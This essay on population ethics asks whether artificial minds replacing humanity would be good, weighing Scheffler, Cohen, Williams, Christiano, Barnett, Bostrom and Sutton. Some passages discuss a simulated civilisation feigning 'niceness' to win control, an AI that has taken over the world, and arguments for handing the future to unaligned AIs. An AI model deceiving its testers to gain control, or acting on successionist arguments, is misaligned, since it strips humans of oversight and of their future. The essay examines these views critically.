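Samuel Scheffler's work on future generations suggests something else that might be lost. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a variation based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but humanity has become infertile. Scheffler conjectures that many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher might understandably stop looking for a cure for cancer that would take fifty years to find, but he thinks that even reading and music might come to seem less worthwhile.

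In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that we have reasons other than beneficence to care about the future, and that these may be more important. Valuing something partly means wanting it to last. People who value a language or a musical tradition have reason to want successors who will carry it on, even if some other population would be better off.

This gives Shiller two difficulties. First, replacement might require a greater sacrifice from us than his principle allows. If people's lives would seem emptier without the prospect of human successors, then replacement would make them worse off long before the last human died. Second, a successor population could thrive and still abandon everything we care about.

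But Scheffler's reasons don't clearly favour human successors over artificial ones. A composer might be glad that artificial minds would play and extend her music for ten thousand years, and dismayed that her human descendants would find it tedious. The cancer researcher's work would be less useful to artificial minds, since they never fall ill. On this approach, it matters most whether the successors would continue the things we value. C's people would continue our concerts but not our love of forests, so people today would have mixed reasons to want them as successors.

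### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, defended a bias in favour of existing value in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He thought we have reason to conserve particular valuable things, not merely to maximise the amount of value in the world. If a museum could dissolve a good painting to make pigments for a slightly better one, it should normally keep the painting it has. Cohen thought other considerations could outweigh this reason, and he saw no reason to conserve injustice.

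One of Cohen's examples was his Oxford college. All its members will eventually leave or die, but the college can survive them. Someone who cares about it does not want an institution with better scholars to take its place. Humanity might be valuable in a similar way. Shiller's proposal would not kill any existing person, but it would end humanity, which has continued through many generations.

Shiller's few small communities would preserve the species, but much of what people value about humanity requires more than the species' survival. So few people could not sustain thousands of languages or a film industry.

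Cohen's principle is less help if the replacement would be much better. He thought we should sometimes give up existing value for a large enough gain, and Shiller expects the gain to be enormous. If Cohen is right, a world of artificial minds has to be better than a human one by some margin before we have reason to make the exchange, but his principle doesn't specify how large that margin should be.

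### Whose side are you on?

In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity. He thought that we care specially about human beings because we are human, and that this needs no further justification. He argued that this concern doesn't depend on believing that humans are important to the universe, and that the universe has no point of view from which anything is important.

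Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens, far more intelligent than we are, who arrive and conclude that the world would be better without us. Some humans might examine the aliens' reasoning, find it sound and offer to help. Williams thought the appropriate question to ask these people was "Which side are you on?"

Shiller would be one of the people Williams had in mind. Shiller understands why creatures attached to their own existence would resist his conclusion, but he compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex, race or subculture, and asks readers to set it aside. A white supremacist could also ask which side you are on. Williams anticipated this comparison and replied that racists have usually felt a need for further reasons, such as the claim that other races are less intelligent, and that these reasons are false. "He is a human being" does not seem to depend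 on any further reason.

This shows a difference between most racists and most people who favour humans, but it doesn't show that loyalty to a species is better than loyalty to a race when neither rests on further reasons. A racist who gave no reasons would still be wrong. Family loyalty is a better comparison for Williams. Parents may save their own child before two strangers, and hardly anyone thinks they must first show that their child is better.

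The arguments from attachment challenge Shiller's conclusion about what we should do, but they give much less reason to doubt his claim that the artificial world could be better. Loyalty to a child does not make a parent a good judge of children. The father in Pallies's example could cheer for his daughter at the gymnastics competition without claiming that her routine was the best. Likewise, humans might be entitled to keep the Earth for their descendants even if artificial minds would make it a better world.

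### What an AI wants and how well it fares

Shiller's successors deserve consideration because things can go well or badly for them. In a 2018 post, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished this property from having preferences whose satisfaction we would regard as morally desirable. An unaligned AI, meaning one that neither shares human preferences nor acts on them, might have either property or both. If it could suffer, mistreating it would be wrong. Christiano thinks the two properties are related in complex ways, and that the second matters more for the long-run future.

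An AI can be conscious without wanting to create a good world, and the reverse is also possible. A conscious AI that wants only to cover planets with steel cubes could be miserable if its makers tormented it, but if they gave it a galaxy, it would fill that galaxy with cubes. An AI that felt nothing might want to fill the same galaxy with flourishing people, and we could be very glad to see it succeed.

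These examples also suggest why an AI's preferences matter more in the long run than its welfare. Its preferences determine how it uses everything it controls, while its welfare is only one of the things it affects. Suppose the cube-maker's delight is worth 1,000, far more than any human life. If its galaxy could have supported a trillion people at 60 each, its delight makes up for almost none of the loss. Christiano worries that people who rightly want to protect AIs will slide from "we should care about this AI's welfare" to "we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do". Anyone who treats a population's satisfaction as proof that what it wants is good makes a similar move.

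Many people feel that we should welcome AIs as our descendants whatever they do with the universe. According to Christiano, this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, when we could just as accurately compare them to corporations. He suggests imagining an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit, instead of automated children making strange art among the stars. He concedes that the PepsiCo future might be valuable, and that neither comparison is accurate.

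Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* includes a related exchange between Robin and Katja. Katja would not mind if she came to like different foods, but she would mind losing the underlying value of eating food she likes. She worries about AIs that just want to make profit. Robin points out that people already want profit, and she replies that they mostly want it for something else, such as being liked. Her distinction could help separate harmless changes of taste from serious losses, but it isn't always obvious which values are underlying. C's people could say that they still value enjoying their surroundings and have merely lost a taste for trees.

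### Handing over to a civilisation like ours

Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs might be good successors. In his example, we simulate the evolution of life on a computer until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. They would be unaligned, since nobody designed them to want what we want, but they might value many of the same things.

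Christiano's main argument for handing over control is based on cooperation. Many civilisations may face a choice between risking extinction and trusting a civilisation they have simulated. If they all trusted others that would do the same, each would have some chance of benefiting from another's trust. We might be one of the simulated civilisations. He would therefore hand over control only to a civilisation that was "nice", meaning roughly that it would do the same in our position, and he would test for this before letting it out of the simulation.

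*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary written by a human with the help of language models, points out that a simulated civilisation could pretend to be nice in order to win control. It also finds niceness hard to define, even among humans. A test of niceness, like a test of contentment, cannot rely on answers that the civilisation would give whether or not it was nice. One advantage of Christiano's approach is that if the simulated people do not know they are being observed, their makers can watch how they treat one another instead of asking them.

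Even if we knew how to build a good unaligned successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned AI because it would give us more time to decide what kinds of mind should exist. We could still choose artificial successors later. He treats the unaligned successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too difficult. Someone who wants a universe full of artificial minds can agree with him, since the disagreement is about when to make an irreversible choice and how much evidence to require first.

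### Barnett on unaligned AI

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is more sympathetic to them. He argues that, for a total utilitarian, making AIs share human preferences may be roughly neutral in value. A utilitarian values satisfied preferences or pleasant experiences, whether or not anyone shares her tastes. If AIs' preferences will be satisfied either way, making them match ours seems to gain nothing.

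The argument would fail if aligned AIs were more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious or to create other conscious beings, but Barnett doubts both. A civilisation of conscious paperclip-makers is conceivable, and he sees no great moral difference between wanting another paperclip and wanting a luxury wristwatch. Octopuses and humans probably became conscious independently, since their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. This suggests to him that consciousness arises readily in complex minds. He also expects unaligned AIs would not be completely alien, because they would be trained on a great deal of human writing.

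Barnett also does not think that humans would use an aligned AI to fill the universe with happy beings. Few people are total utilitarians, and when people create other conscious beings, they usually do so for a purpose such as eating them. Most people also want to preserve wild nature, where unaligned AIs might instead build data centres that supported vast numbers of conscious minds. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls privileging human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial perspective. He would give unaligned AIs some control over the future, just as he would give some to human children who did not share all his values.

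Barnett still sees a reason for alignment: existing people want to live, and AIs that shared human preferences would probably keep them alive and improve their lives. He rejects "human species preservationism", the view that the survival of the species matters over and above the people now alive. On this view, it could be right to delay a cure for ageing by a century if doing so cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 80 million of them in expectation, while the delay would let billions die. Barnett calls the view speciesist and considers that a decent reason to reject it.

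Scheffler and Cohen show that opposition to replacing humanity need not be a crude preference for one's own species. People may want languages, institutions and friendships across generations to continue, and the total welfare of the people now alive does not capture this. But Barnett is right that a total utilitarian cannot appeal to such reasons.

Total utilitarians have a different reply to him. The amount of welfare in the universe may depend mostly on the share of its resources deliberately used to create good lives, rather than on welfare produced as a by-product of making wristwatches or paperclips. Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 units of resources, and each unit produces 100 units of welfare if used for that purpose but only 1 otherwise.

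| | Resources used to create good lives | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned AIs | 5% | 5,950 |
| Unaligned AIs with no interest in others' welfare | 0% | 1,000 |
| Unaligned AIs with some interest in it | 8% | 8,920 |

In the first row, 50 units produce 5,000 and the other 950 produce 950. A small minority of altruists therefore produces most of the value, and it hardly matters that most humans are not utilitarians. If unaligned AIs had no such minority, their civilisation would be far worse even though everyone in it got what they wanted.

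Barnett can respond that some unaligned AIs might also care about conscious experience, as in the last row, since they would be conscious themselves and would have learned human moral concepts. This is possible, but he acknowledges that an AI can have human concepts without human preferences, just as a novelist can understand cruelty without being cruel. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, argued in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that caring about strange beings' happiness is one of the human values an AI might lack. Anyone who hopes unaligned AIs will build a wonderful civilisation therefore has to explain why the AIs would want one too.

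A hedonist must also consider that the AIs might not be conscious. If humans certainly are and the AIs are 70% likely to be, an AI population would need about 1.43 times as much welfare, if conscious, as a human one for the two to be equal in expectation. Barnett's view would still hold after this adjustment if artificial minds were much more numerous or lived much better, but the 70% figure would be little more than a guess.

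### A civilisation with nobody in it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most extreme case in *Superintelligence* (2014), comparing it to a Disneyland without children. He imagined a society with technology far beyond ours and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything now on Earth, but with no being who is conscious or whose welfare matters morally.

Bostrom supposed that competition might gradually produce this outcome even if nobody wanted it. Firms made up of digital minds could hand over more and more tasks to specialised programs that did them faster and more cheaply. If a program for calculation or negotiation works just as well without feeling anything, a firm that keeps paying for whole, conscious minds will lose business to one that doesn't. Eventually the economy might consist only of specialised programs trading with each other.

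Step 1 of the argument from contentment would be false of such a society, because there would be nobody to be satisfied. The people in Nozick's tank at least have the experiences they describe, but these programs would have none. An outsider might still be deceived, because the programs could have inherited the habit of describing themselves as content and might do so more consistently than any human population. Their factories would also run well, and none of them would complain.

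Philosophers disagree about whether a being must be conscious to have interests. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* reports several views on which a being can deserve moral consideration because it has desires or goals, even if it feels nothing. On these views, a civilisation without consciousness could still be full of satisfied desires. Barnett similarly thinks preference utilitarians should care little whether the AIs are conscious. Bostrom's description excludes this possibility, since he specifies that nobody's welfare matters morally. But a preference utilitarian might think very highly of an actual civilisation of unconscious programs with goals, even though a hedonist would see nothing of value in it.

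A reader's comment on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* draws the hedonist's conclusion that a future with vast numbers of unaligned AIs might be wonderful if they were conscious but would be dead if they were not. The two futures could look exactly alike from the outside.

We might never know whether we had created minds, a doubt that Shiller calls very reasonable. His first assumption sets it aside for the sake of argument, but anyone who acted on his conclusion would have to face it. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and an artificial one is worth 300 if its inhabitants are conscious and nothing if they are not. Replacement has the higher expected value if the chance that they are conscious is above one in three. But if people could learn more by waiting a century, they could then replace humanity only if the evidence for consciousness was good, and they would lose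 little by the delay compared with a future that might last millions of years.

*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter, addresses the same argument to an imagined AI that has taken over. It suggests that the AI should preserve humanity because it might later discover reasons to have done so. The letter grants that the AI might find strong arguments for humans to cede their existence. But extinction would be very hard to undo, so an AI unsure about those arguments would have reason to wait.

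### Successors as offspring

Since 2025, advocates of AI successors have argued less about population ethics and more about what is likely to happen. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by reward. He reasoned that no single authority governs humanity or gives it a common view of how the world should run, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

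Sutton also thinks that people can choose whether to see the artificial minds that replace them as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. He favours pride, and regards the change from evolved beings to beings designed by other minds as a great transition in the history of the universe.

The four steps don't address whether the successors' world would be good. Each could be true of Bostrom's society of unconscious programs, which would not warrant pride. Even if the successors are conscious, calling them offspring does little to settle whether pride is warranted. Parents are usually proud of their children partly because they approve of what the children become, and a mother whose son runs a protection racket may love him without being proud of his work.

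Daniel Faggella, who writes about the future of AI, sets a higher standard. He calls an artificial mind a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He emphasises that it should be conscious and should keep expanding its own capacities instead of repeating itself. In June 2025 he hosted a symposium in San Francisco on what would make a successor worthy. He doesn't think every powerful AI would qualify, so he also worries about companies racing to build powerful AI.

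Under his definition, the verdict depends on what "we" would gladly prefer. This is the present standard or, if people first have to think carefully, the reflective one. Neither the successor's own approval nor its power is enough. The two qualities are still open to dispute, because a conscious mind that kept expanding might not care about anyone else's welfare, and Christiano would want to know the purpose of its expansion.

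Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing high-stakes decisions to reflective AIs. This proposal is narrower, since people could let such AIs decide a great deal without letting the AIs replace them. The AIs might recommend replacement, but they might equally conclude that humans should stay.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit asks why the idea of replacement is spreading. He suggests that many people who work on AI or follow it closely are uncomfortable because they admire the technology or help to build it, yet believe it could destroy humanity. Believing that replacement would be noble or inevitable relieves this tension, so the belief is likely to spread whether or not it is true.

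This resembles Elster's account of the fox, who comes to despise what he cannot have, except that the successionist comes to welcome something she thinks she cannot prevent. If Kulveit is right, enthusiasm for AI successors among people who expect them anyway is weak evidence that those successors would be good. But his explanation doesn't show that the enthusiasts are wrong, and their opponents have motives too, since most people would rather not believe that the world would be better without their descendants.

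Elster's tests suggest asking whether someone with such an attitude would still favour replacement if humanity could easily avoid it. Sutton's four steps give no reason to, because they concern only what will happen. Shiller does offer a reason, arguing that people should choose replacement even if they could keep the Earth for their own descendants.
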